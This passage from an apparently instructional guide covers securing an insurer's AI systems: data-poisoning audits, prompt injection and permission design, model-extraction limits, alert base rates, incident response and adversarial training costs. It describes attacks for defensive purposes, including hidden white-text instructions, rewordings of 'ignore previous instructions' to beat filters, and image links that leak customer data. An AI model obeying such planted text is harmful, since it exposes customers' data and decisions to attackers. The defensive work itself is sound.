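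No one who labels claims should be able to approve a snapshot. At the insurer, a claims manager who can't change labels could approve the snapshot after reviewing the automatic checks and any disagreements between first and second labels. A dishonest investigator would then have to get past those checks or persuade the manager to help.

One useful automatic check compares each week's claims with earlier ones. It has to cover individual garages and investigators, because the ring's claims would hardly affect the totals. The ring's garage normally has 40 claims a year, or about 0.8 a week, and the ring adds nearly six a week. If genuine claims arrive independently, a garage of that size will have five or more in a week only about once in 800 weeks. An alarm set at five claims a week would go off in most weeks of the attack. With 500 such garages, the insurer would also get about 30 false alarms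 a year, plus a burst after every hailstorm.

The ring could avoid the alarm by spreading its claims across 50 garages, but its claims would then make up only about 13% of the data on each garage instead of 88%, which should weaken the attack.

The NSA suggests that abrupt changes in a system's data or performance are more likely to come from an attack, and slow ones from drift, the natural change in data over time. A fraud ring that knows this will start slowly, so the insurer should compare each week's claims with a fixed baseline from a year ago as well as with the previous week's.

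A trusted reference set can reveal harmful changes that these counts miss. It contains claims that two investigators have examined, and nobody who labels or trains on the ordinary data can edit it. The insurer can add some of the 20 randomly checked claims each week, provided it keeps them out of training. The developer trains one model with the new training claims and another without them, then tests both on the reference set. If the new claims make the model miss known frauds, the manager holds them back.

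Six false claims a week may be too few to affect the result, so the developer should also repeat the comparison every three months, leaving out the whole quarter's claims. Even this may find nothing if the reference set contains no claims from the ring's garage.

### Auditing 500,000 claims

Comparing new data with old won't help if the old data is already poisoned. Suppose the insurer has 500,000 past claims, almost five years' worth, and System A trains on the latest year. If 0.1% of the claims are poisoned, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 contains at least one is:

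1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

For a 95% chance, the sample needs about 3,000 claims. The total number of claims makes little difference, so an audit of the latest year alone would also need about 3,000. The share of poisoned claims matters much more:

| Share of claims poisoned | Sample for a 95% chance, if reviewers recognise every poisoned claim | Sample if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 600 |
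| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 60,000 |

Reviewers may recognise fewer than half of the ring's claims, because the ring designs them to look honest. If they recognised only one in ten, a sample of 3,000 would have a 26% chance of revealing the problem. They could recognise more by phoning claimants or checking that the damaged cars exist, but this would take longer.

Reviewing 3,000 claims at five minutes each would take 250 hours, which is more than the six person-weeks the insurer has planned for all its checks on training data. A sample of 1,000 would take about two weeks, and the insurer can improve it by choosing only 500 of the claims at random. It could take the other 500 from the 50 garages whose claims have grown fastest, ten from each. If the ring's garage is one of them, about nine of its ten claims will be false, and a reviewer is far more likely to notice nine similar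 claims side by side than one among a thousand.

The random half is still necessary because other poisoned claims may come through garages that haven't grown. If reviewers found no poisoned claims in those 500, the insurer could be 95% confident that less than about 0.6% of all its claims were recognisably poisoned.

Random review is impractical for finding poisoned documents in the largest text datasets. A reviewer would have to read about 1.9 million documents for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 250 poisoned documents in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, assuming that clean documents are about as long as poisoned ones. The NSA advises organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it for now.

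The insurer already relies on somebody else's checks for System B. The NSA recommends asking a model's developer to certify that the training data included nothing known to be compromised. The insurer should ask, but such a certificate wouldn't cover poisoned data that nobody has found yet.

### Weekly retraining

System A takes in about 2,000 new claims a week, and the NSA recommends repeating verification whenever new data enters a model. The insurer therefore needs automatic checks that run every week, with a person to review the exceptions. A company that trains a model only once can instead spend two weeks auditing the data beforehand.

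Frequent retraining also helps an intruder with only brief access. Suppose the intruder changes labels for one week, then restores the originals to hide the attack. If the insurer retrained once a year on a date the intruder didn't know, the false labels would have about a 1 in 52 chance of reaching a model. With weekly retraining, they will reach one unless a check stops them.

The insurer could wait eight weeks before training on new claims, which would give investigators time to discover some of the fraud. Carlini and colleagues proposed a similar delay for copies of Wikipedia. They estimated that volunteers would catch 90% of malicious edits within a day, compared with 50% within five minutes. But the insurer's delay would mean that System A learned about new kinds of fraud two months late.

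If confirmed frauds entered the training data early and only honest claims were delayed, a car that went on sale last month would appear there only in fraudulent claims. System A might then learn to flag any claim from an owner of that car.

The insurer's plan leaves the checks on training data until months 6 to 9. By then System A will have retrained more than 20 times on data that nobody has saved. The insurer should therefore start saving and hashing weekly snapshots in the first two months, when the engineer starts keeping old models. The audit and the comparisons between batches can wait.

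### The exit test

A colleague who didn't build the checks tests them on a copy of System A's data pipeline.

| What the tester does | Required result |
|---|---|
| Starts training with an approved snapshot | Training runs |
| Changes one label in the snapshot | The training job stops and alerts System A's owner |
| Tries to approve a snapshot from an investigator's account | The system refuses |
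| Adds six claims in one week from a garage that normally has 40 a year | The manager gets an alert that names the garage |

The tester then picks a claim that entered the training data at least two months ago and tells the team to treat it as poisoned. By the end of the day, the team must list every snapshot and model that included the claim, restore the last snapshot from before it arrived, verify the hashes and retrain System A. The new model's parameters may differ from those of the model originally trained on that snapshot, because training involves random numbers, but its results on the reference set should differ by no more than the usual variation between training runs.

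The restored snapshot may still contain other poisoned data, so the tester also asks for the latest audit that covered it. Finally, the tester asks who last changed the label on the chosen claim, and when. If the team has to search old emails for the answer, the insurer fails the test.

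## Protecting and monitoring the running service

Hashes and signatures protect the model and its training data, but they do nothing about a harmful request. Customers send photos to System B and questions to System C all day, and the insurer can't refuse to accept them. It needs seven controls where requests arrive and answers leave, built roughly in this order:

1. Authenticate callers. Every customer logs in, and every program that calls a model has its own credential.
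2. Limit permissions. A customer can send photos only for their own open claim, and only the claims software can ask System A for a score.
3. Check the form and size of each input before it reaches the model.
4. Limit the rate of requests, both for each account and in total.
5. Log every request, including the rejected ones, with the account, time, model version, output and any action that followed.
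6. Restrict what an output can trigger. System B can propose a payment but can't make one.
7. Look for unusual patterns in the logs.

Rate limits come after logins, and detection comes after logs, because each depends on the earlier step. Restrictions on outputs also come before detection because they reduce the damage even from attacks that nobody notices. On the first day, however, the insurer should switch on whatever basic logs its servers already offer, as an exception to this order.

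### What input validation stops

Input validation rejects requests of the wrong form, size, source or rate before the model acts on them. A program can apply these rules without judging the content. For example, System B might accept only JPEG files under 10 megabytes from logged-in customers (an invented rule, like the insurer's other details).

| Input | Result |
|---|---|
| A damaged file designed to crash the image software | Rejected |
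| A 2-gigabyte photo | Rejected |
| A small file that unpacks into an image 50,000 pixels square, which would fill 7.5 gigabytes of memory | Rejected, if the program reads the dimensions before unpacking the file |
| A web address in place of a photo, pointing to one of the insurer's internal servers | Rejected |
| A well-formed photo, retouched to mislead System B | Accepted |
| A genuine photo of somebody else's car | Accepted |
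| A policy document from the approved folder, with instructions to System C in white text on a white page | Accepted |

The first four can crash a server or give an intruder a way in, so the checks are worth having. The last three pass the format checks, and stricter ones won't catch them. Recompressing every photo may destroy some fine pixel patterns, but an attacker who knows about this step can allow for it, and a painted-on dent will survive. For the policy documents, the insurer can convert each file to plain text, which makes white text visible, but an employee still has to read the result before approving it.

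### Prompt injection and permissions

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, one of its technical directors, calls the comparison between the two dangerous. Developers who have dealt with SQL injection may make that comparison and expect to fix prompt injection in a similar way.

A database can keep commands and data apart, but a language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can mark outside text or train the model to give it less weight, which makes an attack harder but doesn't create a boundary between commands and data. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

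Filters have the same weakness. One that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions" will miss endless rewordings. Suppose the insurer buys a far better filter that blocks 99% of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, somebody who tries 300 wordings will probably succeed at least once:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

An attacker who learns from each refusal may need fewer attempts. The filter is still useful, because 300 failed attempts in the log are easier to notice than one successful attempt.

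David C's article recommends treating the model as a "confusable deputy", a program that people can trick into using privileges they don't have themselves. The designer should assume that anyone whose text the model processes can use every tool the model can use. The article also quotes a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's.

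System C currently reads only policy documents. If the insurer also wants it to tell customers how their claims are progressing, it is much safer for the software around the model to fetch claims using the logged-in customer's permissions. The easier design is to give the assistant an account that can open any claim and a standing instruction to show customers only their own, but one successful injection could then expose every claim. Under the safer design, a customer might still get the model to request a neighbour's file, but the claims database would reject the request, however it was worded, because ordinary code enforces the permissions.

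If System C later read emails from garages, the insurer would have to cut off its access to customers' files while it did so, because anyone can send an email containing hidden instructions. The chat page should also show only text and links to the insurer's own site. Otherwise, hidden instructions could make the assistant include an image whose web address contains a customer's details, and the customer's browser would send those details to the attacker when it loaded the image.

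Many organisations asked for similar controls when NIST invited comments on the security of AI agents. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists narrow credentials, least privilege and enforcement by fixed rules among the most repeated requests. These requests are opinions rather than test results, but the case for permission limits doesn't depend on measuring how well a model resists injection, because the limits still apply when the model fails to resist.

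Permissions can't stop System C from telling a customer that flood damage is covered, because the system has to be able to answer customers. The insurer can have ordinary code display the relevant policy clause under each answer, and leave decisions about cover to staff. Some risk will remain, and David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate it. An insurer might reasonably accept that risk for an assistant that explains policies, but not for one that approves payments.

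### Rate limits and model extraction

Copying an image model usually takes far more queries than fooling it once. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) attacked three models that sort small images into ten categories and return only the category. They trained copies using 1,000 to 45,000 queries. In one scenario, the attacker used only artificial images, and the attack worked about as well as earlier ones that needed roughly a hundred times as many queries.

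Suppose System B limits each account to 20 photos a day. A thief who needed 45,000 answers would take more than six years with one account, but only 23 days with a hundred. Those hundred accounts would send 2,000 photos a day to a service that normally receives about 330, so a count of total traffic would reveal them. A thief who needed only 1,000 answers could spread them over a month and add about 10% to the traffic.

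It is hard to say how good a copy a thief could make from 1,000 answers. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found that only a small fraction of the attacks could be compared with one another. A strict query limit will slow a thief down, but the insurer can't assume that any particular limit would prevent theft.

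Thieves can also open more than a hundred accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which many honest customers would exceed. These are the accuser's own figures, but they show why a limit per account isn't enough for a service that anyone can join. The insurer is less exposed because each account needs a paid policy. Accepting photos only for an open claim would make theft harder still, since the thief would also have to file a claim for each account.

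Reducing the detail in each answer takes even less work. If System B returns "repair 51%, replace 49%", the thief learns that the photo is close to the dividing line between the two, where extra information improves a copy most. The word "repair" alone doesn't reveal this. Every earlier paper that Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber found comparing the two kinds of output concluded that probabilities produce a better copy. System B should show its probabilities only to claims handlers and give customers one estimate, rounded to the nearest $100. Rounding also hinders a customer who retouches a photo in small steps, because most steps won't change the answer.

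A more aggressive defence is to send suspected thieves plausible but corrupted scores, so that the copied model learns the errors. *Caliber* (2026) proposes this because detecting a thief only allows the operator to cut off an account, and a stolen model can be traced only after the thief has released it. The defence may suit a company that sells scores to other businesses. If the insurer used it, any honest customer under suspicion would receive a false repair estimate.

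Buyers should also be careful with claims that a product "prevents extraction". *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) argues that such a claim is meaningful only for a stated number of queries, a stated number of different inputs and a particular interface. The paper sets no limit on the work attackers do on their own computers. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), a benchmark for language models, gives six attacks the same number of queries and tests whether rewriting the protected answers before training on them helps the attacker. System C's supplier should be able to describe its tests in the same terms.

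Query limits can protect training data as well as the model. In *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), combining query limits with a training method that makes a language model less likely to reproduce its data left 0.03% of the tested samples extractable. The limits help only if the service can link queries to individual users, which is another reason to require logins first.

### How many alerts are real

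The insurer could buy a detector for manipulated photos. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 photos that arrive each month are manipulated, and the detector catches 80% of those but raises a false alarm on 2% of genuine photos. It would catch 40 manipulated photos, miss 10, and raise 199 false alarms on the 9,950 genuine ones. Only 40 of the 239 alerts, or about one in six, would be real.

The detector seems much more accurate than that because people tend to notice the 80% and the 2% and forget how rare manipulation is. If *p* is the share of photos that are manipulated, *c* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is:

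*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With the same detector, the result depends heavily on *p*:

| Manipulated photos per 10,000 | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 200 | 1 in 51 |
| 50 | 40 | 199 | 1 in 6 |
| 500 | 400 | 190 | 2 in 3 |

Alerts that are right one time in six can still be useful. If staff picked 239 photos at random, they would find about one manipulated photo instead of 40. Checking the alerts at five minutes each would take staff about 20 hours a month. But the insurer can't reject claims automatically because of an alert, since that would turn away 199 honest customers a month. An alert should lead to a polite, low-effort step, such as asking for another photo.

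A second check can increase the share of alerts that are real. Suppose staff compare each flagged photo with the garage's invoice, and this confirms 75% of the manipulated photos but also 10% of the unaltered ones. Of the 239 alerts, 30 real ones and about 20 false ones remain, so three in five are real. However, the insurer misses another 10 manipulated photos. The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both wrongly flag the same unusual cars, more false alerts will remain.

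Measuring the false-alarm rate accurately takes a large test. If the supplier tried the detector on 200 honest photos and got four false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. At 5%, only one alert in 13 would be real. The insurer should run the detector on a month of its own photos before anybody acts on the results.

Alarms work much better when they are triggered by events that should never happen. For example, System C has no reason to request a document outside the approved folder, and nobody should use its credentials from outside the insurer's network. Rules that detect such events produce few false alarms and take only hours to write. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls in particular, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. The insurer should spend the first of its seven weeks for monitoring on these rules and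 on traffic counts, then consider a photo detector.

### Why incident response belongs in the first phase

*Security & Privacy* leaves incident response until its last phase. This order has some justification, because preparing to respond to attacks leaves a small team less time to prevent them.

That argument is weak for four basic preparations: logs, a named owner, a known-good version of each model, and a tested way to restore it. These take little to set up, and no one can create missing logs or old model versions after an incident.

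Most published guidance supports preparing for incidents early. RAND's table of controls across a system's life includes incident response from the design stage, whereas monitoring of the running system begins only at deployment. *Defending AI Systems*, from the industry coalition CoSAI, advises organisations to list their AI assets and set up response teams before any incident. NIST's announcement of the latest revision of SP 800-61, its incident response guide, describes incident response as something to integrate across an organisation's operations. None of these sources measures the benefit of preparing early. The stronger reason to do so is that it takes little time, about one week of work for the insurer.

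The engineer can take that week from later phases instead of the reserve. The first-year plan has two weeks for logs in the second phase and two for practicing model restores in the third. Moving half a week of each into the first two months gives the engineer enough time to turn on the basic logs, send them to an account that the servers can't edit, and restore one old model.

The test matters because a saved model may not work, for example if it needs an older library or a different list of labels. As a defence, System B's servers refuse any version that the registry has withdrawn, so whoever restores an old model must first put it back on the approved list. Staff should discover this during a rehearsal. For System A, the insurer should keep at least a year of weekly models, because a slow poisoning could have affected the last ten or twenty of them.

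Restoring a model doesn't help against every attack. If a customer has learned how to fool System B with retouched photos, last month's version will probably have the same weakness. It is better to send photos of that kind to an assessor. For System C, the insurer can restore earlier documents and standing instructions before it reconnects the assistant.

Thirty days would be too short a time to keep logs. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a security company's co-founder, gives recent examples of delays in detecting, reporting or confirming incidents. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. In each case, a victim that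 deleted its logs after two months would have had none left from the time of the incident.

Investigators may need System C's full conversations, but customers mention illnesses in them, so long retention creates its own risk. The insurer could keep the conversations for six months in a store that only two employees can open, and keep the shorter records of accounts, times and model versions for two years.

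### NIST's plans for attacks on AI systems

Organisations are deploying AI faster than they update their incident plans, according to Robert Saul, who manages a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services. He wrote this in speaker notes that NIST (2026) published for a workshop in May. More than 400 people took part in the workshop, and NIST published its findings on 2 November as Internal Report 8621. NIST intends to update SP 800-61 and to work on monitoring, evidence and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026).

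MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a Part A of the update on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed a similar division at the workshop in *AI Incident Management*. Their first category includes prompt injection, model theft, poisoning and attacks through suppliers, and their second includes harm from a model's ordinary mistakes.

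An attack and an ordinary error can look the same at first. If System C promises a customer that flood damage is covered, the cause might be a planted instruction or a simple error, and the insurer can tell which only from the logs. The insurer should have the same contact and the same first step for both, which is to save the conversation and the documents the assistant read. It should save them promptly because the model may give a different answer the next time.

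ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists other problems participants raised. Ordinary network monitoring may not reveal prompt injection. Isolating one server may not stop an agent that can act through other services, so responders may also need to revoke its credentials. Suppliers often hold the technical records an investigation needs, and participants wanted contracts to cover notification, evidence and audit rights. The insurer could ask System C's supplier for such terms at the next renewal.

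These are plans and opinions, not finished guidance. At the same workshop, Nelson (2026) was still asking which real incidents justified a change, in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*. MeriTalk reports that NIST has set no deadlines. The current edition already covers the basic steps, and an organisation that waits for the new one before naming an owner or saving a model could wait a long time.

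### The exit test

A colleague who didn't build the controls starts with System B. They send a photo without logging in, a photo for another customer's claim, a text file renamed as a JPEG and a file over the size limit. The service must reject all four, log each attempt and still accept a normal photo. The colleague then sends a burst of photos from several test accounts, keeping each account within its own limit, and staff must notice the burst the same day.

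For System C, the tester assumes that an attacker already controls the model. The tester replaces the model's output with requests that a hijacked assistant might make, such as opening a neighbour's claim, reading a document outside the approved folder or displaying an image from an unknown website. The surrounding software must block every request. Trying to trick the model with clever prompts would show only that those particular prompts failed.

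Finally, the tester picks a claim from two months ago. Within an hour, staff must find out which version of System A scored it, what score it received and what happened next. They must then restore the previous month's model on a test server within four hours, while System A's usual engineer is on holiday. If they have to phone the engineer for a password, the insurer fails the test.

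## Deciding whether adversarial training is worth it

Adversarial training came last in the insurer's risk ranking, and even that overstated its value because the ranking left out the extra mistakes that an adversarially trained model makes on ordinary photos, which can cost more than the attacks.

### How the training works

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its average error on the training examples. In adversarial training, the developer first searches for the small change to each example that raises the error most, then trains the model on the changed version. The idea is older, but the standard form comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote the aim as one formula:

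min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

Here *x* is a photo, *y* is its correct label and θ stands for the model's parameters. The loss *L* measures how wrong the model's answer is. δ is a change to the photo, and *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make. In the most common tests, *S* contains every change that moves each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. People can hardly see changes this small.

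If the worst-case loss were close to zero on every photo, no change in *S* could fool the model. Nobody can calculate the exact worst case for a large network, though, so developers search for a very bad change and assume that nothing much worse exists. The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start with a small random change to the photo.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss for every colour value in the photo.
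3. Move every value a fixed distance, such as 2, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has moved more than 8 from the original.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often ten times in all, then update the parameters using the altered photo.

Mądry and colleagues had some evidence for the assumption. They ran the search from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, and the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. A search like this could still miss a much worse change.

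The repeated search makes training take much more computation. Ordinary training calculates one gradient per update. Ten attack steps add ten more, so the developer does about eleven times the gradient work. Each attack step saves some computation because it needs the gradient only for the photo, not for the parameters. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put ten-step training at nine times the computation of ordinary training. If fine-tuning System B took a day (an invented figure, like the insurer's other figures below), the adversarial version would take nine to eleven days.

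The insurer might also need a bigger model. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD attacks, some learned nothing useful and gave the same answer for every image. A bigger model costs more to run on every photo, so the extra expense continues after training ends.

### Results on standard benchmarks

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image models by how well they resist small changes to an image. It tests each model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lists a lower score if somebody finds an attack that works better. Most of its entries use CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photos of ten kinds of object. It has separate lists for CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds and larger photos. On ImageNet, attacks may change each colour value by only 4 out of 255.

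| Benchmark | Model | Correct on ordinary images | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Best on the leaderboard, by Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Best on the leaderboard | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet | Most robust under AutoAttack | 78.8% | 62.1% |

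Adversarial training helps, since the ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong. But seven years after the method appeared, even the best CIFAR-10 model fails on about one attacked image in four.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones. Papers on robust models rarely make this comparison, so a buyer who reads that a model is 84% accurate can't tell whether the defence lowered its accuracy by 2 percentage points or 10. On ImageNet, the 30 robust models were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary models with the same architecture. One was slightly more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, and the largest drop was about 20 points. Bunzel took the ordinary models' scores from published sources instead of retraining the models, so small differences mean little, but an average gap of 8.5 points is hard to explain by this method alone.

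One faster version of adversarial training listed by RobustBench reaches 43.2% accuracy under attack, nearly as much as Mądry and colleagues' method, with a smaller network but only 83.3% accuracy on ordinary images. Faster methods can also fail abruptly. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a fast method called N-FGSM almost matched ten-step PGD on CIFAR-100 when the permitted changes to the images were small. At the largest permitted change, its accuracy under attack fell to 0%, compared with 4.1% for PGD.

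Developers can also lose the benefit by training for too long. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows a network whose accuracy under attack peaked just after the developers first lowered the learning rate, then fell significantly as training continued. Developers therefore have to measure accuracy under attack throughout training and keep the version that scores highest.

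### Whether more computing power would help

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million artificial images and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β + *E*

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but *E* remains. Better artificial images reduce the loss too, so the researchers let *B* and *E* depend on image quality. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 will level off at around 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computing power.

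In the same researchers' small human study, people also got about 90% of the attacked images right. The attack sometimes alters a tiny picture so much that the original label no longer fits, so the last 10% may be a fault in the test. Raising a model's accuracy on attacked images from 74% to 90% is still impractical with current methods, because it would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors.

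The best model trained on 300 million artificial images of ten kinds of simple objects. The insurer receives only 120,000 photos a year, so it should expect results closer to the middle of the leaderboard than the top.

### Changes that the training didn't cover

The developer chooses *S*, and the formula covers nothing outside it. A customer who photographs somebody else's car, or uses photo-editing software to paint a dent onto a door, makes a change far larger than 8 per colour value.

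Some protection carries over to kinds of attack not used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier against attacks that could change each pixel by up to a fixed amount. The classifier kept much of its accuracy when they instead limited the combined size of the changes, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they raised the per-pixel limit slightly above the one used in training.

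*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 image models on six kinds of change, including masks laid over the picture, altered objects and shifts in style. Adversarial fine-tuning helped one common type of network cope with a wider range of structural changes but not with changes in colour. That is discouraging for System B, because somebody who turns a scratch into a dent will usually change the colours and shading. Making a model ten times larger reduced the attacks' success rate by 13.4% on average, while using ten times as much training data reduced it by 3.2%.

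Choosing *S* is harder still for System A. A fraudster can change a claim's wording, amount and garage, but not the policy's start date. Adding 8 to every field would produce claims that nobody could file. The developer would have to list the changes a claimant can make and write a search that tries them. This work would probably take longer than the training.

### Why the attacker has to adapt

Defences that appear to work often fail against an adaptive attack, which a tester designs for a particular defence using knowledge of how it works. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that when the developers of AutoAttack ran it on more than 50 defended models, they found that the original papers had often overstated accuracy under attack by more than ten percentage points.

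Many of the overstatements come from gradient masking. The defence makes the gradients useless for the search, so PGD fails to find harmful changes that still exist. An attacker can then find them without gradients, or find them on a similar model and reuse them. *Auto-ART* cites work showing that even TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, suffers from gradient masking under some settings.

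On RobustBench, a defence called k-winners-take-all scored 18.5% under AutoAttack and 7.4% after testers restarted one of the attacks 30 times. Another defence, which added a special layer to an existing robust model, scored 71.3%, but its score fell to 64.2% when testers tried images they had altered to fool the existing model. Four other published defences on RobustBench are around 90% accurate on ordinary images but less than 2% accurate under attack.

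AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, so developers can end up building defences that withstand it and little else. The paper behind the leaderboard, *RobustBench*, therefore invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags its result as doubtful. In 2025, researchers found much the same problem in language models, where attackers who adapted to published defences got past most of them.

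The insurer should ask any supplier that calls its model robust who attacked the model in testing, what they knew about the defence and how long they spent. A score from the supplier's own standard test is only an upper limit on the model's robustness.

### Conflicts with other defences

Adversarial training can also weaken defences the insurer already has. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) built a system that applies defences in different combinations and measures the effects. They started with 35 published defences, but 11 had no public code and 6 more had bugs that kept them from running. They ended up using 11 and tested over 700 combinations of them.

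They compared 15 pairs with earlier research and counted a conflict whenever a measure, such as accuracy or resistance to attack, got worse by more than a set threshold. Eight pairs conflicted, including all five that involved adversarial training:

| Defence combined with adversarial training | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Backdoor removal after training | Deletes hidden behaviour from a finished model |
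| Watermarking | Teaches the model odd answers that prove who owns it |
| Fingerprinting | Recognises a stolen copy by how it behaves |
| Differential privacy | Limits what the model reveals about any one record |
| Explanation methods | Show which parts of an input led to the answer |

Adversarial training conflicts with watermarks because a watermark depends on the model responding strangely to a few special inputs, and adversarial training tends to suppress such responses. The other results are less certain. Earlier studies reported no conflict with fingerprinting or explanation methods, perhaps because they used different tools or data.

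The stage at which a developer applies each defence also matters. Removing unusual examples before training improved the results of both that defence and adversarial training. The insurer's planned checks on training data should therefore work well with adversarial training, but trying to remove a backdoor from the finished model might not. Order mattered even between two steps taken before training, since removing unusual examples and then adding a watermark usually worked better than the reverse.

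Sharma and colleagues used one small network and only CIFAR-10, so the insurer can't assume System B would behave the same way. The insurer would have to rerun the tests for all its other defences after adding adversarial training.

### What a certified defence guarantees

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no change from a stated set, applied to a particular input, can alter the model's answer. If the proof and the software are correct, no later attack can break that guarantee.

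Models with such proofs can be inaccurate or slow. RobustBench includes one, from 2020. It classifies only 44.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the proof covers 32.2% of all the test images, close to the model's 32.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. This network is old and very small, and newer methods may do better. A popular one, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote, so the model must run many times for each image.

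Like the training, a certificate covers only the stated set of changes. The insurer could have a valid proof that no invisible pattern will change System B's estimate and still pay for damage to the wrong car. The proof also doesn't show that the original estimate was right.

### The break-even point for System B

Suppose adversarial training would lower System B's accuracy on ordinary photos from 95% to 88%. This is close to what Mądry and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. With 10,000 photos a month, the number of errors would rise from 500 to 1,200, an increase of 700. Now suppose that a fraud ring sends 50 manipulated photos that month and the training stops 15 of them:

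700 / 15 ≈ 47

The insurer therefore gains only if stopping one manipulated photo saves it more than it loses from about 47 ordinary errors, and this comparison leaves out the 20 weeks of work.

The calculation assumes a campaign every month, but the extra errors occur whether or not anybody attacks. In its risk ranking, the insurer gave manipulated photos a 50% chance of causing a $200,000 loss in a year. If that loss comes from one campaign of 50 photos at $4,000 each, the insurer can expect a campaign about once every two years. The training would cause 16,800 extra errors in that time:

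| Accuracy lost on ordinary photos | Extra errors a month | Errors per photo stopped, with a campaign every month | Errors per photo stopped, with a campaign every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 700 | 47 | 1,120 |
| 2 points | 200 | 13 | 320 |
| 1 point | 100 | 7 | 160 |

Stopping 15 photos at $4,000 each saves $60,000 per campaign, or about $3.60 for each of the 16,800 errors. At $30 an hour, that pays for about seven minutes of a claims handler's time to correct an estimate or answer a complaint. If assessors already catch 60% of the manipulated photos, and the same share of those the training would stop, the saving falls to about $1.40 per error.

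With a loss of only 1 point, the insurer could afford $25 per error, and the training might pay for itself if the work were cheap. But the insurer has no good reason to expect a loss that small with its own data.

The insurer could instead keep the ordinary model for its estimates, run the robust one beside it, and send a photo to a person when the two disagree. Models that are right 95% and 88% of the time must disagree on at least 7% of photos, which means at least 700 extra checks a month, or about 58 hours of work at five minutes each. The insurer could reduce the load by checking only expensive claims, but an assessor already reviews those.

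### When to do it early

Adversarial training belongs early in the plan when attackers control the input, errors can endanger people, and no person or second sensor checks the result before the system acts on it. System B meets only the first condition. The delivery vehicle from the risk ranking could meet all three if it had only a camera. Its developers should build *S* from physical changes, such as stickers, paint and odd lighting.

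Adversarial training is also easier to justify if somebody else has already done most of it. The RobustBench project offers more than 80 robust models for download, and an organisation about to replace its base model could try one of them. Fine-tuning on ordinary photos may remove some of the model's robustness, so the organisation would have to test it again afterwards.

Changing the process often takes less work than adversarial training when the answer can wait a few minutes. The insurer could have customers take photos inside its own app, which would ask for an extra photo from a random angle with the number plate visible. A customer who had prepared an invisible pattern for one photo would then need it to work on another they couldn't plan. Checking the number plate would also catch many photos of the wrong car, which adversarial training would not do. If this took three weeks to build,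 it would take less than a sixth of the time adversarial training would, and it would not affect System B's accuracy on ordinary photos. The payout review would not affect that accuracy either.

Neither measure suits a system that has to act within a second, or one that handles far more inputs than people could check. Owners of such systems should first look for a second source of evidence, such as radar on a vehicle, and consider adversarial training if they can't find one.

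### The exit test

An organisation that goes ahead should write down the accuracy it needs, on ordinary and on attacked inputs, before it trains anything. Somebody outside the development team then does the following:

- Compares the old and new models on the same ordinary photos, including rare types of car and damage, where a loss of accuracy can hide inside a good average.
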